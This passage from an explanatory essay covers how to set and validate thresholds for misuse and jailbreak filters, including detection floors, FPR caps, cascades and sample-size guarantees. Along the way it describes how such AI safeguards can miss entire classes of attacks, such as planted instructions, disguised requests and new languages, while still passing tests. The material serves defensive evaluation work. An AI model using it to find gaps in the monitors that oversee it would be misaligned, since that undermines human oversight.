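A floor of 70% on the validation images would not have prevented this, because the detector caught 71% of the attacks there, and the test jailbreaks came from a different source. With another model, Gemma 3, the detector caught 71% of the attacks in the test images, including 99% of those from one collection of planted instructions, but it missed all 140 from another. A detector can therefore meet a single floor for all attacks while missing every attack of one kind. Separate floors for each kind would reveal the failure, provided the developers have examples of that kind.

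### A floor that is too low

A floor can also be so low that it excludes only the worst filters. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a cascade for crop insurance in Kenya, where farmers photograph their maize. The first stage decides whether a plot looks damaged, and the second decides whether the cause is drought or weeds. A missed case can cost a farmer a payout, while a false alarm leads to an unnecessary review, so the first stage had to recognize at least 95% of damaged plots. It also had to recognize at least 40% of healthy ones, which allows an FPR of up to 60%.

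They applied both floors when choosing among versions of the first stage saved during training. They scored each version by its precision at the highest threshold that satisfied both floors. A version with no such threshold scored zero and couldn't be chosen, so it was again possible for none to qualify.

These floors exclude useless filters. With random flagging, the two rates always add up to 100%, so any pair of floors that adds up to more than 100% rules out random flagging. These floors add up to 135%.

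At the threshold of 0.5 that Hagbe and colleagues highlight, the first stage caught 97.4% of damaged plots in the validation data, but it also sent 57.6% of healthy plots on to the second stage. In the test data, it sent on 526 healthy plots (55.1%). The second stage can't answer "healthy", so all 526 got a false diagnosis, usually weeds.

A stricter floor seems to have been achievable. Hagbe and colleagues also reset the threshold of a simpler model without a separate first stage. On clear test photos, it recognized 96.5% of damaged plots and flagged 37.8% of healthy ones, so it would have met a floor of 60% of healthy plots correctly cleared. They reject it partly because it would send 81% of photos to the second stage, although their own cascade sent 86%. Their stronger objection is that the simpler model diagnosed damage less well when photos were blurred or discolored.

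### Medicare's limits on both rates

Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, sets limits on both errors when it decides which cancer screening tests to pay for. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, extends coverage to non-invasive biomarker tests for colorectal cancer in *National Coverage Determination 210.3* (2026), effective 8 June 2026. Under CMS's published criteria, a test can qualify on performance in two ways. Sensitivity is the medical term for the detection rate, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate (FPR).

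| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First set of criteria | at least 90% | at least 87% |
| Second set of criteria | at least 79% | at least 90% |

If CMS required only the specificity, a test that told everyone they were healthy would qualify.

The two sets allow different trade-offs. Suppose 500 of 100,000 people screened have cancer. A test that just meets the first set finds 450 of them and gives about 12,900 false alarms, while one that just meets the second finds 395 and gives about 9,950. The first test finds one more cancer for every 54 extra false alarms.

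Fixed limits can rule out a test that misses them only narrowly. A test with 88% sensitivity and 89% specificity meets neither set of limits, although its two rates add up to 177%, which equals the total required by the first set and exceeds the total required by the second.

The criteria have also changed over time. In 2021, CMS required blood tests to have a sensitivity of at least 74% and a specificity of at least 90%, according to Targeted Oncology's *Medicaid Grants Coverage of Blood-Based Biomarker Testing in CRC*. The agency set these limits before there was a test to cover, rather than fitting them to the best existing one.

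### Targets for each stage of a cascade

Individual stages of a cascade can have bad thresholds even when the overall FPR looks fine, so developers can set both a minimum detection rate and a maximum FPR for each stage. Viola and Jones's face detector, first published in 2001, uses this method. The rates multiply across stages, so ten stages that each have a 99% detection rate and a 30% FPR give an overall detection rate of 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% and an overall FPR of 0.30¹⁰ ≈ 0.0006%.

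Each stage can therefore let through many false positives but has to catch nearly every face. If each of ten stages caught only 95% of faces, the cascade would catch 60%, and at 90% each it would catch 35%. The detection rate each stage needs is the tenth root of the overall target, so for the cascade to catch 99%, each stage has to catch 99.9%.

These products are exact if each stage's rates are measured on the items that reach it. If developers instead test every stage on all images, multiplying the rates assumes that the stages make independent errors. Without that assumption, the detection rate still has a useful lower bound. Ten stages that each miss 1% of all faces can miss at most 10% in total, so the cascade catches at least 90%. But the false-positive rate may be no lower than a single stage's. If all ten stages wrongly accept the same 30% of non-face images, the cascade's FPR is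 30%.

The earlier cascade with a poor detector (*d* = 1) in front of a good one (*d* = 3) shows how it helps to set a floor on the share of harmful items one stage must catch. The poor detector catches 84% of harmful items when it forwards half of benign traffic, but only 39% when it forwards a tenth. A first-stage floor of 80% would have stopped the engineer from tightening that detector to save compute. A floor of 95% would force the detector to forward 74% of benign traffic. The cascade would then save little compute, and the team would see that it needs a better first stage.

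### Weighted costs

Instead of fixed limits, developers can put a price on each kind of error and look for the lowest total. Kramár and colleagues did this for Gemini, with weights of 50 on the FPR and 5 on the miss rate. If lowering the threshold a little raises the FPR by Δ*F* and the detection rate by Δ*T*, their weighted error falls only if 5Δ*T* is greater than 50Δ*F*, or

Δ*T* / Δ*F* > 50/5 = 10

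The left-hand side is the slope of the ROC curve, which at any threshold equals the likelihood ratio of items with that score. This is therefore a Neyman–Pearson rule again, except that the weights now fix the cutoff *k* at 10, and the cutoff determines the FPR.

In the normal model, the ratio is above 10 for scores above *d*/2 + ln(10)/*d*. This gives the following best settings.

| *d* | Best threshold | FPR | Detection rate | Weighted error |
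|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 77% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 2.15 | 1.6% | 44% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 2.80 | 0.25% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| 0 | none: never flag | 0% | 0% | 9.1% |

As the detector gets worse, its best setting approaches never flagging. ROC curves for normally distributed scores are very steep at the far left, so at *d* = 1 a few items are still worth flagging. With a real detector, there may be none. Suppose the steepest part of its curve runs from zero to a detection rate of 20% at an FPR of 3%, a slope of 6.7. The weighted error at that point is 10%, compared with 9.1% for never flagging, and lowering the threshold further raises the error.

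If the weights reflect how harmful each error is, this result is correct, because the detector isn't worth using. But someone might still deploy the winning setting and report its excellent FPR. To avoid this, developers can calculate the total weighted error of never flagging and of flagging everything, and check that the chosen setting beats both by a useful margin.

The weights themselves are easy to misread. Feng and colleagues write the expected cost in terms of individual errors. If a false alarm costs *C*_F, a miss costs *C*_M and the base rate is *b*, the expected cost per request is

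*C*_F × (1 − *b*) × FPR + *C*_M × *b* × miss rate

When error rates are weighted, the relative importance of one miss and one false alarm therefore depends on the base rate. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, weights of 50 on the false-alarm rate and 5 on the miss rate make one miss as bad as about 1,000 false alarms, although they appear to treat false alarms as ten times worse than misses. If 1 in 10 is harmful, the same weights make a miss slightly less bad than a false alarm. It is safer to decide first how bad a single miss is compared with a single false alarm, and then work out the weights from that.

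That decision is hard because, as Feng and colleagues note, experts often can't supply the costs, and assigning them can be immoral in cases such as severe disease. One fallback they mention is to set the cost of an error in the rare class to the ratio of the class sizes. This weights the two error rates equally, so it is equivalent to using Youden's index and produces many false alarms when harm is rare. Minimizing cost also doesn't keep either error rate below a chosen level, as they point out, so a team that needs a firm limit has to add it separately.

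### Choosing from a Pareto front

If nobody can agree in advance on how much weight to give each type of error or what limits to set, developers can show the decision-makers the available settings. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both error rates and better on one. Removing all dominated settings leaves the Pareto front.

Hagbe and colleagues give six operating points for the first stage of their cascade, and none dominates another. The last column, calculated using the share of damaged plots in their validation data, shows how many healthy plots avoid a false alarm for each extra damaged plot that the higher threshold misses.

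| Threshold | Damaged plots caught | Healthy plots flagged | False alarms avoided per extra miss, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 90.5% | |
| 0.4 | 99.2% | 76.7% | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 57.6% | 3.9 |
| 0.6 | 92.9% | 35.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 83.0% | 18.4% | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 66.0% | 6.4% | 0.3 |

An insurer can use this table without knowing exactly how much worse a missed farmer is than a needless review. If it considers a missed farmer worse than two needless reviews but not as bad as three, it should raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 and no further. Raising it above 0.6 would make sense only if a needless review were worse than a missed farmer, which is the opposite of what the system is for.

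The Pareto front can still include useless settings. Flagging nothing gives an FPR of zero, so only another setting with an FPR of zero can dominate it. Similarly, only a setting that catches every positive can dominate flagging everything. A program that picks a point from the front at random, or picks the one that takes the least compute, may therefore choose either setting. Hagbe and colleagues had to add their own limit, treating only thresholds from about 0.5 to 0.7 as usable.

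### Abstaining between two thresholds

A single threshold may be unable to meet both limits because it forces a decision on every item. A filter with two thresholds can leave an item alone if it scores below the lower one, flag it if it scores above the upper one, and pass anything in between to a person or a better classifier.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, limit two selective error rates, which count only items that get a decision. For a misuse filter, these would be the share of decided benign items that are flagged and the share of decided harmful items that are let through. Within these limits, they aim to leave as few items undecided as possible. They prove that the best rule again uses the likelihood ratio, now with two cutoffs.

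In the normal model with *d* = 2, a single threshold halfway between the averages makes both error rates 16%, and no other single threshold gets both down to 10%. With two thresholds, at 0.6 and 1.4, the filter flags 81 of 1,000 benign items, leaves 726 alone and doesn't decide on 193. About 10% of its decisions on benign items are wrong, and by symmetry the same is true for harmful items, but 19% of all items go undecided.

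This calculation assumes that the developers know both distributions. In simulations with the same separation, Rava and Gang's procedure left 42% undecided on average, because it requires statistical confidence that the limits hold beyond the sample. At *d* = 3, where a single threshold meets both limits, the procedure left only 1.7% undecided.

A filter that can abstain has its own degenerate solution, which is to abstain on every item. Rava and Gang count zero errors out of zero decisions as an error rate of zero. Their procedure deliberately returns this filter when no pair of thresholds passes its checks. That is a reasonable way to report failure, as long as readers see the number of undecided items alongside the error rates.

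They tested the procedure on records of 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, and tried to predict who would reoffend within two years. They randomly split the data 1,000 times and set the same limit for both selective errors.

| Limit on both errors | People left undecided, on average |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35.5% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 20% | 95.8% |

At the 20% limit, the procedure made no decisions in 570 of the 1,000 divisions, and each of these counts as zero error in the summary.

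Minimizing indecision steers the search away from this result when a better one exists, but it doesn't set a minimum standard. A cap on the undecided share does, and reviewers' capacity is a natural basis for choosing it. If reviewers can read 10,000 of every million requests, the cap is 1%. A procedure that can't stay within the cap should report that no setting is acceptable.

When harm is rare, a cap on the overall abstention rate isn't enough. If 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter could abstain on every harmful request and still leave very few requests undecided. That works if a person reviews each undecided request before it gets an answer, because the filter has then found all the attacks. But if undecided requests go through by default, the filter stops none of them, and its selective miss rate is still zero. In that case, developers should count undecided harmful requests as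 misses and apply the detection floor to all harmful requests.

### One choice among five configurations

The methods can disagree even about a short list. Suppose a team has five configurations and expects a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. (All figures are invented.)

| Configuration | FPR | Detection rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Compute per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
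| A: no filter | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: classifier, high threshold | 0.2% | 70% | 1,998 | 700 | 10 |
| C: cascade | 0.5% | 60% | 4,995 | 600 | 3 |
| D: classifier, medium threshold | 1% | 75% | 9,990 | 750 | 10 |
| E: classifier, low threshold | 5% | 95% | 49,950 | 950 | 10 |

B, D and E use the same classifier. C puts a simpler detector in front of it, which forwards 20% of benign requests and 80% of harmful ones.

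| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest FPR | A |
| FPR at most 1%, then least compute | A |
| FPR at most 1%, then highest detection (Neyman–Pearson) | D |
| FPR at most 1% and detection at least 70% | B or D |
| FPR at most 1% and detection at least 80% | none |
| First stage of any cascade must catch 95% | C excluded |
| Weights of 50 on FPR and 5 on misses | B |
| One miss as bad as 500 false alarms | E |
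| Pareto front for the two error rates | A, B, D and E |

A team using the second method would probably notice that A is not a working filter and reject it. It would then choose C, even though B misses fewer attacks (300 rather than 400) and raises fewer false alarms. With a 70% floor, the tie-break hardly matters. Even choosing the lowest FPR, which led to A in the first row, now gives B, a working filter.

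D wins under Neyman–Pearson because it uses the whole false-alarm allowance. It catches 50 more attacks than B but raises 7,992 more false alarms, or about 160 for each extra attack caught. Going from D to E adds 200 false alarms for each extra attack caught. D is therefore the best choice only if a miss is as bad as 160 to 200 false alarms. Below that range B is better, and above it E is. At this base rate, the weights of 50 and 5 treat a miss as being as bad as about 100 false alarms, so B does best under them.

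B dominates C on the two error rates, so C isn't on the front. If the team also counts compute, C is back on the front, because every option that catches more attacks uses more compute. Each added criterion puts more options on the front, which makes it harder to choose one.

The team can also use two thresholds from the same classifier, flagging requests above B's threshold, leaving alone those below E's, and sending the rest to reviewers. Of the harmful requests, the filter flags 700, lets 50 through and leaves 250 undecided, so the selective miss rate, which excludes undecided requests, is 6.7%. The selective false-positive rate is 0.2%. These rates would meet limits of 10% on misses and 1% on false positives, but reviewers would have to read about 48,200 requests. If they can read only 10,000, the team could replace E's threshold with D's, which cuts the reviews to about 8,000. The selective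 miss rate then rises to 26%, so no pair of these thresholds meets all three limits. Without the limit on reviews, sending all million requests to reviewers would meet the other two.

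## How far can error rates measured on held-out data be trusted?

Developers want to limit a filter's true error rates, but they can only measure error rates on samples. The two can differ by chance, and the gap tends to be larger if the developers have picked the best of many results. The rates can also differ because the sample doesn't resemble the real traffic, and collecting more items of the same kind won't fix that.

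### Why a 1% threshold often flags more than 1%

With a 1% target, the usual recipe sets a threshold that flags exactly ten of 1,000 benign items. But the developer cares about the true FPR, which is the rate across all the benign traffic those items represent. Another sample would have given a different threshold, and the true FPR exceeds 1% in about 58% of samples. In nine samples out of ten, it lies between about 0.6% and 1.7%.

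In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed the problem by simulation. They generated 1,000 datasets from the normal model with *d* = 2, each with about 500 benign and 500 harmful items. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured FPR within 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true FPR within 5%. Cross-validation, which averaged the FPR over five parts of the benign data, did no better because it relied on the same items.

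### The umbrella algorithm

The obvious remedy is to aim below the cap, and Tong and colleagues calculate how far below. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that gives scores. The developer chooses the cap α and a tolerance δ, which is the acceptable chance that the true FPR exceeds the cap. The steps are these:

1. Split the benign examples at random into two halves.
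2. Train the classifier on one half, together with the harmful examples.
3. Score the *n* benign items in the other half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. For each rank *k*, calculate *v*(*k*), the chance that the true FPR exceeds α if the *k*th lowest score is the threshold.
5. Take the lowest rank for which *v*(*k*) is at most δ, and flag everything that scores above that item.

A team with a finished classifier can start at step 3, as long as the *n* items played no part in training.

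The formula for *v*(*k*) comes from comparing the threshold with an ideal one, which exactly a share α of benign traffic exceeds. The *k*th lowest score in the sample (the *k*th order statistic) is too low only if at least *k* of the *n* items score below the ideal threshold. Each item does so with probability 1 − α, so the chance follows from the binomial distribution:

*v*(*k*) = Σ (*n* choose *j*) × (1 − α)^*j* × α^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

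If scores can tie, the true chance may be lower than this. The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the classifier.

With 1,000 items, a 1% cap and δ = 5%, the algorithm picks rank 996. The threshold then flags four of the 1,000 items instead of ten, for a measured FPR of 0.4%.

The highest possible rank is *n*, which makes the highest benign score the threshold. This threshold is too low only if all *n* items score below the ideal one, which has probability (1 − α)^*n*. If even that is more than δ, no rank qualifies. The algorithm therefore requires

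*n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For δ = 5%, a cap of 5% requires 59 held-out benign items, a cap of 1% requires 299, and a cap of 0.1% requires 2,995.

Using a sample of only the minimum size lowers the detection rate, because the threshold must then be high enough to flag nothing in the sample, and a single odd item can push it up further. The table shows detection rates at the median threshold in the normal model with *d* = 3, a 1% cap and δ = 5%. A threshold with a true FPR of exactly 1% would detect 75% of positives.

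| Held-out benign items | Share of them the threshold may flag | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 0.83% | 73% |
| 100,000 | 0.95% | 74% |

Increasing the number of benign items from 299 to 10,000 raises detection by 16 percentage points without any change to the classifier. For a company with plenty of benign traffic, this may be the easiest improvement to make.

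The earlier guarantee from Chen and colleagues is much looser. At δ = 5%, it needs at least 18,445 benign items to guarantee a 1% cap, because with fewer items the margin it adds to the target exceeds 1 percentage point. For a 0.1% cap, it needs more than 1.8 million items, compared with 2,995 for the umbrella algorithm. The bound is looser because it limits the error at every possible threshold simultaneously, including thresholds near the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is largest. This also allows a developer to look at the scores before choosing the target. Chen and colleagues present the bound as an option for deployment, but in their own experiments they read detection rates off ROC curves instead of setting separate thresholds.

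Both guarantees assume that the benign items are independent draws from the same distribution as future traffic. If 1,000 requests come from 50 users who each sent 20 nearly identical ones, the sample carries about as much information as 50 requests, which is too few to guarantee even a 5% cap.

### Picking the best of many configurations

The umbrella algorithm's guarantee covers one classifier. If a team applies it to 100 classifiers with independent samples and δ = 5%, the chance that at least one exceeds the cap is 99.4%. If the team then picks the classifier with the best results, it will tend to pick one whose threshold happened to be too low, since a lower threshold also catches more attacks.

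Measured detection rates have the same bias. Suppose 50 configurations all have a true detection rate of 70%, and the team tests each on a different set of 100 harmful examples. The best will typically appear to catch about 80%. If all 50 are tested on the same examples, their results rise and fall together, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

One solution is to calculate bounds that hold for all candidates at once. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) did this for an image classifier that sorted small photographs into ten categories and was right 92.9% of the time. Gogulapati wanted a rule for which of its answers to accept and which images to leave to a person, with at most 5% of the accepted answers wrong. There were 315 candidate rules, one for each combination of five reliability measures, 21 thresholds and three calibration sample sizes. Gogulapati fixed all of them before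 looking at the calibration labels.

For each rule, Gogulapati counted the accepted answers and the errors among them, then calculated a Clopper–Pearson upper bound. This is the highest true error rate at which seeing so few errors would still have at least a given small probability. That probability could be 5% for a single rule, but there were 315 rules, so Gogulapati used 5%/315, or about 0.016%, for each. This keeps the chance that any of the bounds is too low to at most 5%, however closely the rules are related.

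One rule, based on how evenly the classifier spread its probability over the ten categories, accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images and made 15 errors among them, or 1.8%. The upper bound on its error rate would be about 2.7% if the rule had been chosen in advance, but is 4.0% after allowing for all 315 rules. On 10,000 test images, the rule accepted 85% and had an error rate of 2.05%.

Among the rules whose bound met the target, Gogulapati picked the one that accepted the most calibration images. If no rule met it, the result was "not certified" and the system accepted nothing. With 250 calibration images and a 5% target, two of the five measures had no qualifying rule, while the other three could accept about 71% of test images. Gogulapati reports the error rate of an uncertified rule as undefined, whereas Rava and Gang's convention assigns an error rate of zero to a filter that decides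 nothing.

*ShiftGuard* also includes a 10% error target that was too easy. The classifier made errors on only 7.1% of all test images, so accepting every answer would have met the target on those images. The evidence comes from one training run on one dataset, with no test of what happens when the images change.

Gogulapati's bounds limit errors among accepted answers rather than the FPR, but the same correction works for the umbrella algorithm. Correcting for 315 configurations raises the minimum sample for a 1% FPR cap from 299 benign items to 871. With 1,000 benign items, the correction reduces the number that the threshold is allowed to flag from four to zero. In the normal model with *d* = 3, detection at the median threshold then falls from 66% to 42%.

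A team can avoid needing most of these extra examples by choosing the configuration on one set and testing only the winner on a fresh set. The fresh set then has to support a claim about only one classifier, so 299 benign items are again enough. It can be used this way only once, because if the winner fails and the team tries another configuration, the fresh set has become part of the selection.

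### The make-up of the benign set

A measured FPR is an average over whatever benign items the team collected. Suppose a filter flags 0.5% of ordinary requests and 10% of hard negatives, such as questions from toxicology students. If hard negatives make up 10% of the benign set, the measured FPR is

0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.45%

If they make up only 1%, it is about 0.6%. The same filter fails a 1% cap on one set and passes it on the other. A team could meet the cap by adding pasta recipes to its test set.

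If the team instead resets the threshold to flag exactly 1% of the benign set, its new value will depend on the mix of requests in that set. In the normal model, these hard negatives have a mean score of about 1.3, compared with 0 for ordinary requests. The table shows the effect on a classifier with *d* = 3.

| Share of hard negatives in the benign set | Ordinary requests flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Detection rate |
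|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 7% | 60% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 14% | 73% |

The threshold chosen on the set with few hard negatives improves detection but refuses twice as many requests from students. The right threshold depends on how common these requests are in real traffic and how much the company minds refusing them.

A random sample of traffic has the right mix but may contain too few hard negatives to measure. If a sample of 1,000 contains ten hard negatives, a filter that flags 10% of hard negatives in general will flag none of those ten about 35% of the time. A better method is to collect several hundred hard negatives separately, measure the FPR for them and for other negatives, and weight the two rates by their shares of real traffic. The team can then recalculate the overall FPR for any mix without running the filter again.

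### Shift between calibration and use

Even a large, well-mixed sample represents only the traffic it came from. Earlier examples include the Gemini probes that worked on short prompts but not long ones, and Anthropic's classifiers, which had equal refusal rates on WildChat but not in production.

When a classifier makes more errors in use than on held-out data, it can be hard to tell whether the traffic has changed or the difference is bad luck. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) compared detectors of machine-written text, where a false positive means accusing a human writer. They set each threshold to flag 0.1% of 3,000 human texts, which is three texts, and then ran the detectors on 7,521 other human texts. At the target rate, a detector would flag seven or eight of these, but Fast-DetectGPT flagged 21, or 2.8 times its calibrated rate.

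Both sets of texts came from the same benchmark, with nearly the same mix of subjects, so this may not be the shift it looks like. Chance could explain much of the excess, because three texts are a very weak basis for a threshold. If a threshold flags three of 3,000 texts, it will flag 21 or more of 7,521 similar ones about 6% of the time. Cui and colleagues tested seventeen existing detectors as well as their own, so one or two such results wouldn't be surprising. Another detector, Luminol, flagged 26 texts, and RADAR flagged only two. With 3,000 texts, a cap of 0.1% and δ = 5%, the umbrella algorithm would have set each threshold at the highest human score and flagged none of the calibration texts.

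Cui and colleagues found a clearer effect when they had a language model paraphrase the human-written texts. The upper bound on the false positive rate (FPR) then exceeded 1% for every detector they compared. A detector might therefore flag a writer who uses a program to polish their own essay.

The effect was even larger when Chen and colleagues tested their detectors on two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text. False-positive rates ranged from 12% to 92%, and their adjustment with a small labelled sample reduced them to at most 4.1%. A larger sample of the original safe text wouldn't have helped, because it wouldn't have included the new kinds of text.

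A sudden rise in the flag rate after deployment can be a sign of distribution shift, since most flags are false when harm is rare. But a wave of attacks also raises the flag rate, so someone has to read a sample of the new flags before anyone raises the threshold to bring the rate back to normal. Suppose 2% of this week's traffic consists of attacks that score above all benign requests. Resetting the threshold to flag 1% of traffic would let half of those attacks through.

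### How many harmful examples are enough?

Chance affects measured detection rates too, and harmful examples are usually scarcer than benign ones. Suppose a filter catches all 100 harmful examples in a test. A filter that misses 3% of such examples would also catch all 100 about 5% of the time, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3%. With *n* examples and no misses, this bound is roughly 3/*n*.

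| Harmful examples, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These minimum sample sizes match the umbrella algorithm's because the calculation is the same, with harmful items in place of benign ones. The measured detection rate also has to exceed the floor by a margin. To show with 95% confidence that it meets an 80% floor, a filter has to catch at least 87 of 100 harmful test examples. Catching 85 would not be enough, because a filter with a true detection rate of exactly 80% would catch 85 or more about 13% of the time.

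Sandireddy's fire-alarm thresholds have a weaker guarantee, because his procedure keeps the miss rate within its target only on average over many samples. With samples of 999 fire images and a 5% target, the true miss rate exceeds 5% nearly half the time.

Some kinds of harm are so rare that no team could collect enough examples to guarantee a low miss rate. Tong and colleagues used 6,365 historical records to predict state-led mass killings, and only 60 of the records preceded one. Their algorithm reserves half of those 60 for setting the threshold, and 30 examples are too few to guarantee a miss rate below 7.4% with 90% confidence. They suggest that a limit of 20% might be reasonable if political scientists accept a false-positive rate of up to 40%.

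To show this uncertainty, Tong and colleagues replace the ROC curve with a band. For each cap on false positives, the band gives a range that has a stated probability of containing the true detection rate. Calculating it requires held-out harmful examples as well as benign ones. One classifier is clearly better than another at a given cap only if its whole range is above the other's. Two detectors tested on a few dozen attacks will often have overlapping ranges, and then a higher measured rate is not a good reason to prefer one of them.

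The umbrella algorithm needs 59 held-out patients with mesothelioma to limit misses to 5% with 95% confidence, but one lung cancer dataset has only 31 in total. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, propose an alternative that has no minimum sample for setting the threshold. It assumes that the measurements follow normal distributions, so a few patients are enough to estimate the whole curve. The guarantee depends on that assumption, which would be hard to defend for a misuse filter because attackers choose their wording to get low scores.

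### Where the harmful examples come from

These bounds apply only to harmful requests that resemble the test examples. A filter that catches 100 of 100 harmful requests in English might miss every one in another language, and the 3% bound would still be correct for requests like those in the test.

Red-team attacks come closest to what a determined attacker would do, because people develop them against a working system. But the share that a filter catches depends on how the team collected them. If the collection contains only attacks that got past the current filter, that filter catches none of them, and almost any replacement looks better. Attacks taken from production logs favor the current filter instead, because reviewers mostly read flagged conversations, so the harmful ones they find are largely ones it already catches.

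A language model can easily write thousands of synthetic examples, including in subjects and languages for which no real attacks exist, but the examples may resemble each other. Catching 3,000 out of 3,000 seems to limit the miss rate to 0.1%. If the examples are small variations on 30 ideas, the result is closer to catching 30 out of 30, which limits the miss rate only to about 10%. If the same model also wrote the training data, the filter may have learned to recognize that model's style.

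Experts can write examples that would help someone build a weapon, and can tell them apart from harmless background knowledge. But experts are expensive, so there will be few of these examples, and an expert who concentrates on the science may state the request more plainly than an attacker would. A sensible test includes all three kinds of example and reports a detection rate for each. If the rates differ widely, the combined rate depends mostly on how many examples of each kind the team happened to have. Azov and colleagues' detector caught 99% of one collection of planted instructions and none of another, so its combined rate could have been almost anything, depending on the size of each collection.

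### Meeting a detection floor with an easy test

A detection floor is meant to exclude useless filters, but a useless filter can still meet it if the test set is too easy. Suppose 90% of the harmful test examples are blatant requests, with *d* = 4 in the normal model, and 10% are disguised, with *d* = 1. At an FPR of 1%, the filter catches 95% of the blatant requests and 9% of the disguised ones. Its overall detection rate of 87% meets an 80% floor. If the proportions are reversed in real use, the filter catches 18% of harmful requests overall.

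An even simpler filter, one that only looks for the names of twenty nerve agents, could meet both the cap and the floor. If every harmful example in the test contains one of those names, the filter catches them all. If the benign set contains only everyday conversations, its measured FPR is close to zero. In use, the filter would also flag chemistry students and journalists who mention these agents, and it would miss anyone who avoids the twenty names.

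Teams can check whether a held-out test is too easy by running a crude filter, such as a list of keywords, on it. If the filter passes, passing the test doesn't show that a more complex classifier is any good. Adding harmless requests that contain the keywords and harmful requests that lack them makes the test harder for a keyword filter to pass.

### Subgroups and new test data

Averages can hide differences between subgroups, so teams should also report both error rates separately by factors such as language, subject, prompt length and type of attack. Cui and colleagues did this for false positives, requiring the 95% upper bound on the FPR to be at most 1% for each of eight kinds of text. Fast-DetectGPT flagged none of 1,000 Wikipedia articles, but it failed on poems and Reddit posts, where it flagged eight and five texts, giving bounds of 1.4% and 1.05%. RADAR had the fewest false positives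 overall, with two, but both were among only 521 reviews, so it failed there with a bound of 1.2%.

RADAR's failure shows that a small subgroup can fail simply because it is small, so a report should give each group's size as well as its rate. Checking many groups also raises the selection problem again. If each of eight independent bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 34%. Allowing each bound only a 5%/8 chance of being wrong keeps the overall chance to at most 5%, but raises the bound for a group with no flags among 1,000 items from 0.3% to about 0.5%.

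Setting a separate threshold for each group can produce a filter that never flags anything in some groups. Cui and colleagues tested a method, MCP, that sets a threshold for each range of text lengths. With a false-positive target of 0.1%, MCP needs at least 999 human-written texts in a range to flag anything there. At the default setting, most ranges had fewer, so MCP flagged nothing in them, and its false-positive and detection rates there were both zero.

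Test sets also become less reliable with reuse. Each time a team compares versions of a filter on the same harmful examples and keeps the better one, the filter becomes more closely fitted to those examples. Attacks change too, and once developers add a newly found attack to the training data, it no longer tests whether the filter can recognize attacks it hasn't seen. Teams therefore need a regular supply of new examples, including some that nobody uses until the final check.

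When a team replaces a test set, it should also run the old filter on the new set. Suppose the old filter caught 90% of the attacks in the old set and the new filter catches 75% of those in the new set. If the team publishes only these two rates, readers can't tell which filter is better. If the old filter catches only 60% of the new attacks, the new filter is an improvement and the attacks have become harder to catch. If the old filter still catches 90%, the new filter is worse.
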